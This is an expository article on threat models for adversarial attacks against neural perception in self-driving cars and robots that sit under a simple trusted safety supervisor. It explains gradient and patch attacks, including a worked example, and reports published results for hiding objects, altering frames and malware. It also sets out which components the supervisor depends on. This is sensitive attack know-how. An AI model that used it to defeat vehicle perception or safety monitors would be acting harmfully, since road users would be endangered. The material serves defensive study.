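# Threat models for attacks on machine perception when a safety supervisor is trusted

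## The parts of a supervised perception system and of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and which parts of the system the defender assumes the attacker cannot reach. Self-driving cars, delivery drones and warehouse robots need one because they act on neural networks' interpretations of sensor data, and people can build objects that cause those networks to make errors. Defenders usually cannot prove that a particular network is free of such errors. Verifying even simple properties of a deep network is NP-complete, as Bansal, Kim and colleagues point out in *Perception Simplex* (2022), so every known method can become impractically slow as the network grows.

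Engineers can leave the network unproven and add a safety supervisor, a much simpler program that can overrule the network and apply the brakes. An attacker who knows everything about the network might then still fail to cause a crash. The extent of this protection depends on what the supervisor relies on.

### One camera frame, from lens to brake

The perception pipeline uses learned detection and tracking to turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides it into sensing, data processing, inference, and the transfer of results to planning and control. A frame from a car's forward camera passes through all four stages in a fraction of a second.

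The camera delivers a grid of pixel values. Software filters and calibrates the frame, aligns it in time with data from the other sensors and, in some cars, fuses it with that data. A neural network, the detector, then returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("truck", "pedestrian") and a confidence score. The software drops any box whose score is below a threshold, so the system can miss a truck even when the network classifies it correctly.

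The tracker links boxes in successive frames into tracks, each of which follows one object over time. It predicts where each known object should appear next, rules out new observations that lie too far from the prediction (gating), and matches each remaining observation to the most plausible object (association). The planner uses these tracks to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into commands for the actuators (steering, throttle and brakes).

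Errors pass down this chain, so if the planner receives no record of a truck, it plans a path through the place where the truck stands. Errors also feed back into the chain, because the car's movement determines what the camera records next. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts this feedback at the centre of its account of attacks on robots. At 15 metres per second, a car whose camera takes 20 frames a second moves 75 centimetres between frames. Most trackers keep track of an object through a gap of one or two frames, so an attacker who wants the truck to vanish from the plan generally has to keep it undetected for longer.

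Not every machine keeps the stages apart. TransFuser++, a driving model that Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) use in *Synergistic Simplex*, goes from camera and laser data to driving commands in one trained system, though it does expose some intermediate results, such as lane boundaries. Whatever its internal divisions, the whole of the unverified part, networks and planner together, is the learned layer. (Papers also call it the "ML layer" or "mission layer".)

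### What the supervisor may override

Runtime assurance pairs an unverified component with a simple, verifiable one that can overrule it. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it for control software as the Simplex architecture, and Perception Simplex applies it to perception. Such a safety supervisor has a monitor, a switching rule that determines when to intervene, and a simple fallback action that it takes when it intervenes. The supervisor is meant to keep a safety property true, which is a precise statement such as "no collision with a stationary obstacle".

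In Perception Simplex, the learned layer is Apollo 5.0, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The supervisor uses data from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and its detector has no neural network. The detector compares the angles between neighbouring laser returns, treating flat stretches as road and steep rises as obstacles. The supervisor then checks whether the learned layer has reported each obstacle. If the learned layer has missed one and the car could hit it before stopping, the supervisor brakes. It can also cap the car's speed. These are its only two interventions, and both act downstream of the planner, on the commands sent to the actuators.

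This job is deliberately small. The supervisor does not have to distinguish a truck from a wall. Bansal and colleagues show that the mathematical problem of reaching a destination without hitting anything depends only on the combined region that all the obstacles occupy, so a detector that finds this region can skip classification. This reduces computing time. In their simulations, the LiDAR detector took at most 38 milliseconds, while object segmentation in Apollo took up to 129 milliseconds.

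The supervisor cannot steer and does not judge plans. If a deer jumps into the road and the learned layer fails to detect it, the supervisor brakes. Once the learned layer detects the deer, the supervisor lifts its override, even if the car then hits the deer, because hitting it may be better than swerving into other traffic and the supervisor cannot tell whether it is. The supervisor's guarantee covers obstacles that the learned layer misses, but not bad decisions about obstacles that layer detects.

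### Adversarial inputs

Perception networks can miss obstacles even when nobody is attacking them. A driver-assistance system failed to detect a truck in the car's path before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, and a white semi-trailer went undetected before another fatal crash in 2019. An adversarial input is an input, or a physical object, that someone has designed to make a model err. Liu and colleagues distinguish failures by cause. An obstacle missed by accident is a safety failure, and the same obstacle missed because of a hostile pattern is a safety failure that an attacker has induced. The outcome may be the same, but an attacker can look for the defender's weak spot.

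The classic construction treats the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image *x*, a classifier *f* and a wrong answer *t* that the attacker would like, find the smallest change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*.

Early attacks of this type made changes too faint for a person to notice. An attacker on the road has to alter a real surface rather than pixels, and the change has to keep working as distance, viewing angle and light vary, which usually makes it larger and plainly visible, though not obviously hostile. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition and put black and white stickers on road signs so that classifiers misread them. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch that, when pasted on the hood of a car, hid the car from YOLOv3, a widely used detector.

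### Goal, knowledge and capability

The most widely used vocabulary for such attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), the current edition, classifies attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, among other things.

Attacks can be classified by three goals. An integrity violation makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. A privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data. It matters here mainly as a first step toward other attacks, since an attacker who has stolen a model can study it at leisure.

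Threat models distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully. For a perception network, this means knowing at least the architecture and the weights, which are the numbers set by training. Vassilev and colleagues also include the training data, and extend the term to attackers who know which defences are in place. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

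The white-box assumption is sometimes realistic, since anyone can download Apollo. Often it assumes more knowledge than real attackers use. When researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had only cropped, masked or blurred images. The main reason to assume full knowledge is that a defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything does not depend on a secret that might leak.

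Capability is what the attacker can do. The NIST taxonomy lists control of the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, along with the ability to query the model and limits on control over training labels. An attacker who hangs a patterned panel on a truck controls only the inputs at the time of use. The attack budget limits how much this attacker can change, for example by capping the size of the panel.

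An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capability, though the phrase "full access" can blur the two. A person may know every weight in a car's network without being able to change any of them, and a mechanic can unplug a camera without knowing anything about the network that processes its images. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish knowledge from capability, but they leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, and much of the danger to a vehicle comes from those attacks. *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers on vehicle perception by where they intervene. The table adapts its examples.

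| Reach | What the attacker can touch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Signs, road markings, other vehicles | A counterfeit lane marking |
| Sensor signals | Light or laser pulses on their way to a sensor | Laser pulses captured and replayed into a LiDAR after a delay |
| The vehicle | Sensors, mountings, control units | A mechanic who tilts a camera or installs altered firmware |
| Network | Messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment | A traffic light that transmits the wrong colour |
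| Software supply | Updates, maps, stored algorithms | A malicious update sent over the air |

Any row can be combined with any grade of knowledge. For a supervised system, the rows matter more than the grades because the attacker's reach determines whether they can affect the supervisor. White-box knowledge of the camera network does not by itself let an attacker affect the LiDAR or the brakes.

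### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

In computer security, a "trusted" supervisor is one that the system relies on to stay secure. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces this usage to the 1970s and 1980s, and says that trusted components "are those that can hurt you". A component that came with evidence that it would not fail was called trustworthy. A machine's trusted computing base is accordingly all the hardware, software and data whose failure could break the safety property, whether or not anyone has checked it.

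The Simplex designs show the difference between trusted and trustworthy components. The LiDAR detector's central step tells obstacles from ground, and a proof shows that, under stated conditions, this step will find any obstacle taller than a certain height, which grows with distance. The proof does not extend to the later steps that group laser points into separate objects, so the whole detector is trusted although only part of it has been shown to be trustworthy. Bansal and colleagues assume without proof that all sensors give correct and timely measurements and that the brakes engage on command. In their analysis of Perception Simplex, they also set the probability of a fault in the supervisor to zero.

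These assumptions are reasonable for faults that arise by chance, which is the setting the engineers considered. They left deliberate attacks out of scope. A random LiDAR failure is rare, and maintenance can make it rarer. When there is an attacker, whether the LiDAR works depends on whether the attacker can interfere with it, so the assumption that it works needs evidence other than failure rates.

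### The car and the truck

For example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) along a straight road towards a truck stopped in its lane. An attacker with white-box knowledge of the car's camera network has fixed a printed panel to the back of the truck. The network gives the truck a score below the threshold, so the tracker has nothing to track and the planner keeps the car at the same speed.

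The car also has a safety supervisor with its own LiDAR. In many real vehicles the learned layer uses LiDAR too, but here it has only the camera, so that the two routes stay separate. The attacker cannot interfere with the supervisor, its sensor or the brakes. The LiDAR detects a large object on the road that the learned layer has not reported, so the supervisor brakes. At 7.5 metres per second squared, the deceleration in the Perception Simplex simulations, the car needs two seconds and 15 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act.

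Three questions follow:

1. Can the attacker make the car crash into the truck?
2. Can the attacker force the car to stop, here or on an empty road, whenever it suits?
3. Can the attacker divert the car, so that it hits nothing but goes where the attacker wants?

A crash violates the safety property, while a forced stop preserves it but reduces availability, the machine's ability to keep doing its task. The Perception Simplex simulations use this distinction, so a car that stops in front of the obstacle has met the safety requirement but failed its mission. Their scoring doesn't cover diversion, such as when a car follows a counterfeit lane marking into the wrong exit. If the road ahead is clear, nothing in that diversion would trigger a supervisor that checks only for missed obstacles.

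## What white-box access to the perception pipeline gives an attacker

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the network's output, and so design a deceptive panel by systematic search instead of guesswork. Apollo's weights are public. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* that an attacker could buy or rent a commercial car and reverse-engineer its perception software. They consider this plausible because others have done it with Tesla's Autopilot.

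### Deception as an optimisation problem

Engineers train a network by computing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. They use it to adjust the weights and lower the loss. An attacker runs nearly the same calculation, but keeps the weights fixed and computes the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel.

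Instead of looking for the smallest change that works, many later attacks fix the size of the change in advance and look for the most harmful change of that size:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*)) over *δ*, subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

Here *L* is whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the negative of the truck's confidence score, and *ε* is the attack budget. If *ε* is 8/255, no pixel can change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which a person would hardly notice.

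The standard method is projected gradient descent, which repeats one step:

*δ* ← clip(*δ* + *α* · sign(∇*L*)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step size *α*. The clip function then cuts each entry of *δ* back to the range from −*ε* to *ε*. This is the projection. (Despite the word "descent", the attacker is climbing, because the aim is to make *L* larger.)

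Consider a toy classifier that looks at two pixels. It computes the score

*s* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 0.6

and reports a truck when *s* is above zero. For the image (0.6, 0.4) the score is 0.4, so it reports a truck. The attacker sets *L* = −*s*, with *ε* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.15. The gradient of *L* is (−3, 2) and its signs are (−1, +1), so the step proposes *δ* = (−0.15, +0.15), which the clip reduces to (−0.1, +0.1). The new image is (0.5, 0.5), its score is −0.1, and the truck has disappeared.

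Without the weights, the attacker would have to guess whether to darken or brighten each pixel, and only one of the four combinations works. Knowing the weights helps more in larger images. If *n* pixels all have weights of equal size, the right combination moves the score in proportion to *n*, while a random one typically moves it in proportion to √*n*. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the right combination is therefore about 224 times as strong as a typical random one.

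A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, but a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes it each time. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) used 20 steps against neural networks that plan a car's path. The calculation took one to two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

### Patches and changing viewpoints

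An attacker who hangs a panel on a truck has a different budget. The panel's pixels can take any printable value, but the rest of the image is off limits. The panel also has to work at many distances and angles. Write *A*(*x*, *p*, *t*) for the image *x* with the patch *p* pasted into it after a transformation *t*, such as a rotation or a change of size. The attacker then solves

maximise E[*L*(*f*(*A*(*x*, *p*, *t*)))] over *p*,

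where E is the average over many images and many random transformations. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. At each step, the program draws fresh transformations, computes the gradient for the patch under them, and updates the patch.

A patch that has to work at every distance tends to be weaker at some of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, optimised the same attack on stop signs twice, once for apparent sizes of 30 to 100 pixels and once for 30 to 416 pixels. In simulation, the version optimised for the narrower range hid the sign in 70.5% of cases on average, compared with 51.9% for the other.

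The attacker also chooses what to maximise, and this can matter as much as the weights. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked planners that score a fixed list of candidate paths and pick the highest-scoring one. This selection step has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a score-weighted average of all the paths, but only when calculating the attack. They could then optimise directly for a path that runs forward regardless of traffic, drifts sideways or brakes abruptly.

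This attack raised the collision rate of a planner called DiffusionDrive from 1.0% to 38.4%. With the same budget of 8/255, an attack that maximised the model's own training loss raised it to 21.0%, and one that only scrambled the image encoder's output had no effect. The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned path against a recorded scene, so they measure dangerous plans but do not show whether a car would have recovered once it had new images.

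An attacker can even maximise processing time. Chen and colleagues attacked Pix2Seq, a detector that lists the objects in an image one by one until it produces an end marker. Their perturbation makes the end marker less likely, so the detector keeps adding to the list. Processing a frame took 3 seconds instead of about 0.1, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres in 3 seconds.

### Reading the model and writing to the system

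Bouzidi and colleagues tested two attackers with the same knowledge of DiffusionDrive but different access to its input. The attacker who altered camera frames caused a collision rate of 38.4%. The attacker who could only put a patch on other vehicles caused a rate of 13.6%, compared with 1.3% with no patch and 2.2% with a random one. On two other planners, the patch added about two percentage points or less to the collision rate, while altered frames added roughly 18 and 39. The patch is at a disadvantage because a single pattern has to work in every scene, whereas an attacker who can alter frames can compute a new change for each one.

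#### An object in the scene

Two recent studies of robot arms report much larger effects from patches. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacks π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. π0 starts with random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements in ten steps. Tae and Lee optimised a patch to disrupt only the first step, because the later steps carry the error forward. The patch covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image.

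Without a patch, π0 completed 95% of its tasks in simulation. The optimised patch cut its successes by 99.8%, and a random patch of the same size cut them by 3.7%. In the five runs that Tae and Lee traced, the gripper closed on nothing within the first seven control steps, instead of closing around the 46th as it normally would.

This attacker could use the weights for offline calculation but not change them, had no feedback from the robot, and had to use one fixed patch for every task. However, Tae and Lee pasted the patch into each image digitally, always in the same place. This fairly approximates a sticker on a gripper, because the wrist camera moves with the gripper. A panel on a truck grows and shifts in the image as a car approaches, so the result does not directly apply to driving.

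The patch worked poorly on models other than the one it was made for. When Tae and Lee applied the π0 patch to π0's successor, π0.5, it cut successes by 0.4%, or by 8.9% when the patch was larger. A patch made for π0.5 cut π0's successes by 24.7%. An attacker would therefore need the weights of the version the robot runs.

The attack in *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) needed access to much less of the model. It targeted world action models, which learn to predict both how a scene will change and which actions to take. Several of these models use the same public image encoder, which converts pixels into a compact description for the rest of the model. Lu and colleagues optimised a patch to shift the encoder's output as far as possible, using only the encoder and six images from a single task.

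Lu and colleagues used a patch covering about 6.5% of the image to cut the success rate of one model, FastWAM, from 97.65% to zero across 40 simulated tasks. A second patch, for another set of 50 tasks, cut it from 90.86% to zero. Random patches only lowered the rates to 81% and 79%. The optimised patches also left three other models with success rates between 1% and 11%, although the researchers had never queried those models. Keeping a planner secret would give a company little protection if the planner is built on a public encoder.

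Lu and colleagues also report trials on a real robot arm picking up a banana, in which the attack cut FastWAM's success rate from 92% to zero over 50 trials per condition. Elsewhere they state that all their experiments ran in simulation, so it is unclear how the patch entered the arm's camera images. The attack also depends on where the patch is placed. When they moved a finished patch to another corner of the image, FastWAM's success rate recovered to about 94%.

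#### Altered frames

An attacker who can alter frames may not need the victim's weights. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has broken into the computer beside a roadside camera and can edit the video before the detector receives it. The attacker's program finds each pedestrian with its own detector, copies the background from the most recent frame in which nobody stood in that spot, and blends the edges. The victim's detector misses the pedestrian because the edited frame no longer shows them.

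Hasan and colleagues tested this on 191 daytime frames from an intersection in South Carolina. With one detector and 1280 × 720 frames, the attack removed 97.6% of pedestrian detections, including all of them in 94.5% of the frames counted. With a second detector, it removed all pedestrian detections in 70% to 75% of frames. Three programs for spotting doctored images did no better than chance.

These figures exclude frames without a clean background available. The edit took between 0.074 and 0.172 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor, which is too slow for a camera that takes 20 frames a second. The test frames were two seconds apart, so the experiment does not measure the effect on a tracker following continuous video. The method also relies on a fixed camera. In footage from a moving car, the background shifts between frames, so an attacker could not simply copy it from the same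 position in an earlier image.

#### Compromised vehicle software

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, gave the attacker still more access. They used small robot cars that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, with a network that turns each camera image into a steering target. The attacker already has access to the car's software, knows the network completely, and can alter data at any point between the camera and the motor controller. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack.

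| Attack | What it alters | Mean steering deviation | Added processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.02 | – |
| False lane lines from a projector | The road surface | 0.27 | None |
| One gradient step | Frames | 0.27 | 24% |
| Projected gradient descent, ten steps | Frames | 0.42 | 3,360% |
| Overwritten steering target | The network's output | 0.72 | 2% |

The ten-step attack ran on the car's own processor and cut the frame rate by more than two-thirds. Attacks that only delayed or dropped frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but produced deviations below 0.1, so delay explains little of the ten-step attack's effect on steering. Overwriting the network's output had the largest average effect, but results varied so much between trials that its lead over the ten-step attack is uncertain. Overwriting also needed no gradient and almost no computing time. Knowing the weights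 therefore adds very little once an attacker can write to the data downstream of the network.

The projector worked as well as the single gradient step, even though its operator needs no access to the software or knowledge of the weights. But Nguyen and colleagues measured steering, not crashes, and their cars had one camera, no other sensors to compare it with, and no defences.

### Why a fooled detector need not mean a fooled vehicle

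Most studies of adversarial inputs report how often the network errs on single images, which is a component-level result. Measuring the system-level result, which is what the vehicle does, requires a closed-loop test, in which the software drives and each decision changes what the sensors record next. In an open-loop test, the software processes recorded data, so its mistakes don't affect later images. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving models, uses closed-loop tests for this reason.

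Several ordinary parts of the vehicle can keep a detector's error from causing a crash. The tracker is the most important of these when the detector misses an object only some of the time. Apollo's tracker drops a known object after six consecutive missed frames. If an attack hides the object in 71% of frames, independently in each frame, the chance that the detector misses it in all six frames of a given run is 0.71⁶, or about 13%. If the attack hides it in 98% of frames, the chance is 89%.

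Trackers also smooth out position errors. Many use a Kalman filter, which blends the predicted position with the measured one, so a single odd measurement moves the track only slightly. If the system uses sensor fusion, a second sensor may still detect the object. The planner also recomputes its path many times a second, so an error that lasts one frame affects only a short stretch of driving.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies false data in perception that vehicles share with each other. In one of its closed-loop cases, the attacker made another car appear to cut in. The false car survived detection and prediction, but it stayed far enough ahead that the planner did not brake, so the attack failed. In another case, the attacker altered only every second frame, and the hidden obstacle reappeared in an unaltered one. Other attempts in the same series ended in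 collisions at 12 to 14 kilometres per hour.

#### Stop signs at braking distance

Wang and colleagues directly measured the gap between an attack's effect on the detector and its effect on the whole driving system. They reproduced leading attacks that hide stop signs from detectors, printed the signs at full size, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres to get a detection rate at each distance. They then ran a driving simulator with a Kalman-filter tracker and Apollo's planner, randomly deleting detections of the sign to match the measured rates. They ran the simulation ten times at each speed, from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

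The most effective attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time on average, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign.

The detection rates for the 71.2% attack show why the average misleads. They concern YOLOv2, an older detector.

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
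| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The average weights nine distance bands equally, but in the five beyond 20 metres the detector missed even the unaltered sign. The attack made a difference only within the last 10 metres, by which point the tracker had already registered the sign.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how the vehicle moves and stops. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* has an apparent width *s* = *fL*/*D* in the image, where *f* is the focal length of the camera. For a car at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has apparent width *s* is therefore proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common, although the sign appears small for most of the approach. The redesign used the correct proportions and concentrated on the distances that matter, from the point where the detector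 first finds the sign to the point where the car can no longer stop in time.

The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. Against YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, it rose from 0% to 100%, while the overall component-level success rate rose only from 41% to 62%. Component-level success is therefore a poor predictor of violations, since an attack with a high success rate may cause none, and a moderate improvement at the right distances can determine whether one occurs.

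The gap does not protect every kind of object either. Wang and colleagues also tested an existing T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian from a detector, and it caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. Their redesigned pattern raised this to about 82%.

In the example of the car and the truck, suppose the camera network would normally detect the truck at 60 metres. The car needs 15 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. Between those two distances, the car travels 45 metres, its camera captures 60 frames, and the panel's apparent width grows fourfold. The attack can fail in some frames, but it must prevent a stable track for most of that approach.

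#### Persistent errors

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, reached a similar conclusion with an attack that adds an object. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower, printed it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians, and tested it on a driving model in closed loop. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians who stood still with half the pattern each also failed. When the two walked at about the speed of the car, so that the pattern stayed in view, the car came to a full stop in up to half of the runs. The team did not have the model's weights and optimised the pattern on a substitute detector, so white-box access may produce stronger results.

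An attacker can exploit the tracker by causing an error that lasts and looks consistent. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern that shifts an object's apparent position a little further each time the viewing angle changes. The tracker registers the steady shift as real movement, and the car brakes unnecessarily.

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes malware that exploits a Kalman filter's assumption that measurement errors average out to zero. The malware has Apollo's source code and can edit the live camera feed. It shifts an object's detected position by no more than the normal error, but always in the same direction. A small neural network determines when the attack starts. In simulation, this caused accidents in 52.6% of runs, while attacks on random targets at random times caused none.

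The malware edited only camera images, yet it succeeded against software that also used LiDAR. Fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, and a corrupted camera track can still skew that estimate. Tracking and fusion make ordinary attacks harder, but they are parts of the perception pipeline and not an independent safety supervisor. An attacker with full knowledge of them can optimise the attack against them too.

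### What knowledge of the weights does not supply

Changing the weights requires a separate break-in. An attacker who can change them doesn't need to search for a pattern that fools the model, because they can train it to misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears. FlowHijack, an earlier attack on the same family of robot models as π0, works this way and requires control of the training process. Tae and Lee excluded that ability from their threat model, so their results are more relevant to a supervised machine whose software is intact.

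The attacker also lacks the vehicle's live outputs. An attacker can run a copy of the network on any image, but the car's output depends on the frame it has just recorded and the tracks it has already built up. A printed panel cannot adapt to either. Jha and colleagues' malware had access to the live feed, so it could wait for a moment when an error would cause a crash.

Gradients from the camera network apply only to the camera's pixels. They help the attacker choose the colours on the panel, but the colours do not change the distance to the truck, which is what a LiDAR measures. To deceive the LiDAR, the attacker needs another method, such as sending false laser pulses.

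Knowing the weights does not give an attacker direct control of the brakes, steering or throttle. Jha and colleagues assumed that the car encrypts the commands to its actuators, so even their malware could act only by misleading the planner. The attacker with the panel can also mislead the planner, but the safety supervisor's brake command does not pass through the network the attacker has studied.

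## Which components must be trusted, and how they are isolated

The supervisor's brake command bypasses the camera's neural network, but it still has to travel from the supervisor's processor through a data bus and an electronic brake controller to the brakes. An attacker who controls any of these can block the command without knowing the network's weights. Anyone who trusts the supervisor therefore needs a list of everything it depends on. The method for making that list comes from the US military, which wanted computers that could hold secret and public files together.

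### The Orange Book and Rushby's guard

The official definition of the trusted computing base comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a standard that engineers call the Orange Book. The base includes all the mechanisms that together enforce a security policy, a rule such as "nobody without clearance may read a secret file". Designers must draw its boundary so that nothing outside the base needs to be trusted. Secret files should stay secret even if the computer's word processor is full of bugs or a spy wrote it.

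The base can enforce the policy only if administrators enter the right parameters, such as each user's clearance. In a car, the equivalent might be the supervisor's setting for expected braking deceleration.

The trusted computing base can be an entire operating system. The Department of Defense preferred a compact "security kernel", but it also wanted to evaluate existing commercial systems, and many of those spread their protection through the whole operating system. According to the standard, confidence in the base becomes harder to justify as the amount of code in it grows.

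At the centre of the standard is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data against a list of what that program may do. James P. Anderson's company introduced the idea in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, with three demands on any implementation:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough that analysis and testing can be complete.

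Researchers still use these demands, and *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) repeats them almost unchanged.

In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, John Rushby (1984) called the definitions in the standard's first edition "not particularly helpful" and explained them by analogy with an office building. Untrusted clerks work in separate offices according to their clearance. The folders they need are in vaults, one for each level of secrecy. A guard patrols the hallway between the offices and the vaults, and lets each clerk fetch papers only from vaults at or below the clerk's level and deposit papers only in vaults at or above it.

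A reference monitor is like a guard who controls access to secret papers in an office building. If a door connects two of the offices, a clerk with no clearance can walk in and read secret papers even though the guard does his job perfectly. Requiring the monitor to be small enough to verify addresses the guard's competence, but whether clerks can get past him or interfere with him depends on the building. Rushby concluded that a trusted computing base must be more than a monitor, and that its first task is to create an environment in which a monitor can work.

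He added that some buildings could replace the guard with a layout in which each corridor leads only to the vaults that a clerk may enter. Similarly, a car needs no program to check the planner's brake request if the brake controller always applies the stronger of the planner's and the supervisor's requests, because the planner then cannot weaken the supervisor's braking, whatever it sends.

The brake controller must be trusted too, because it takes requests from both the planner and the supervisor. Its position is rather like that of a telephone operator in a bureaucracy with a single outside line. The operator asks callers to identify themselves and connects each one to an office of the right level, and must be trustworthy because every level shares the line.

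### The three demands on a machine that moves

For a supervisor that guards actuators instead of files, "always invoked" means that every command that can move the car must pass through a point the supervisor controls. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* points out that an operating system meets this requirement for files almost automatically, because it lies beneath all the other software. It has no such position over the brakes, because a device plugged into the car's internal network may be able to send brake commands without using the driving computer. The checkpoint should therefore be as close to the actuators as possible.

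Some designs have no component that independently checks whether a plan is safe. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) modelled a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. They traced the path from an operator's typed instruction to the robot's motors and found no such component on it.

A reference monitor for files can wait until a program requests access, and if it refuses, the file stays safe. But a car already moving at 15 metres per second can hit a truck without any further command, so its supervisor must run on schedule, whether or not the planner sends anything, and must be able to brake as well as refuse commands. The car travels 1.5 metres during each tenth of a second of delay.

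For the same reason, "tamper-proof" has to mean that the learned layer can neither change the supervisor's code, memory or settings nor starve it of processor time. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), a post on an engineering blog, gives a related rule for accidental faults: the task that performs an action should not also monitor it for faults. A task that gets the action wrong will probably get the check wrong too.

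The requirement that the monitor be small carries over most easily. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight (1994) proposed a kernel that enforces safety policies independently of the application, so engineers need to verify only a small amount of code. Their work on an experimental neurosurgical device had convinced them that such a kernel would have to run alongside a lot of unreliable software. To avoid writing a new kernel for every machine, they used an automatic translator to generate each one from a set of parameters. The translator and the parameters then become part of the trusted computing base, unless someone checks the generated kernel directly.

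Small programs can still be wrong. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) mentions a comparison of verification techniques that used a version of the traffic-light problem. Most of the programs that researchers built for the comparison contained latent faults that could have caused accidents.

### What a kernel can guarantee

It was not obvious that a method for protecting secrecy would also work for safety. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur. These are wrong actions, such as opening the throttle in front of an obstacle, whereas faults of omission are failures to do something necessary. Other software can act only through the facilities that the kernel provides, so the kernel can rule out an action by providing no way to perform it.

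Ammann gives Rushby's formal version:

for every *α* in op*, *P*(*α*).

Here *P* is the safety property, "op" is the set of all operations inside or outside the kernel, and op* is the set of all sequences of those operations. The property must hold after every sequence.

Under this formula, white-box access to the camera network need not matter. An attacker who has the weights can choose a far more harmful sequence than a random fault would produce, but that sequence is already in op*. Designers of security kernels assume from the start that an adversary wrote all the other software to get around the kernel.

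Nobody can test every sequence of operations, so the proof considers each operation separately. Let *P* be "the throttle is closed whenever the latest LiDAR scan shows an obstacle within stopping distance". Suppose only the kernel can set the throttle, and the planner can only write requests to a particular memory location. A new request does not change the throttle or the scan, so it cannot make *P* false. When the kernel reads the request, it opens the throttle only if the latest scan shows no obstacle within stopping distance. When a new scan shows such an obstacle, the kernel accepts the scan and closes the throttle in a single step. Since no operation can make *P* false, if *P* holds at the start, it holds after any sequence of operations, regardless of how the planner chooses its requests.

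Refusing forbidden actions cannot guarantee that a vehicle always reaches its destination. The planner could circle the block forever or send no commands at all. Neither involves a forbidden action, and no refusal would make the vehicle arrive. To guarantee arrival, the kernel would have to find the route and drive the vehicle itself, which would make it about as complicated as the learned layer it is meant to guard.

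"Never hit the truck" is harder for a kernel to enforce. According to Ammann, a kernel can enforce a property only if it controls the variables in that property. The kernel controls the throttle command, but it can only measure the distance to the truck. A moving car also keeps moving after the throttle closes. The collision guarantee therefore needs a trusted fallback action in addition to refusing commands, and it assumes that the LiDAR measures correctly and the brakes work.

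Traffic lights have the same gap between commands and physical effects. Ammann's kernel sits inside the controller's software and blocks any command that would show green to two conflicting directions. But a short circuit can light both green lamps even when every command is correct. American traffic lights therefore have a separate hardware device, the malfunction management unit, which monitors the signals that reach the lamps and forces the intersection into a flashing mode if they conflict.

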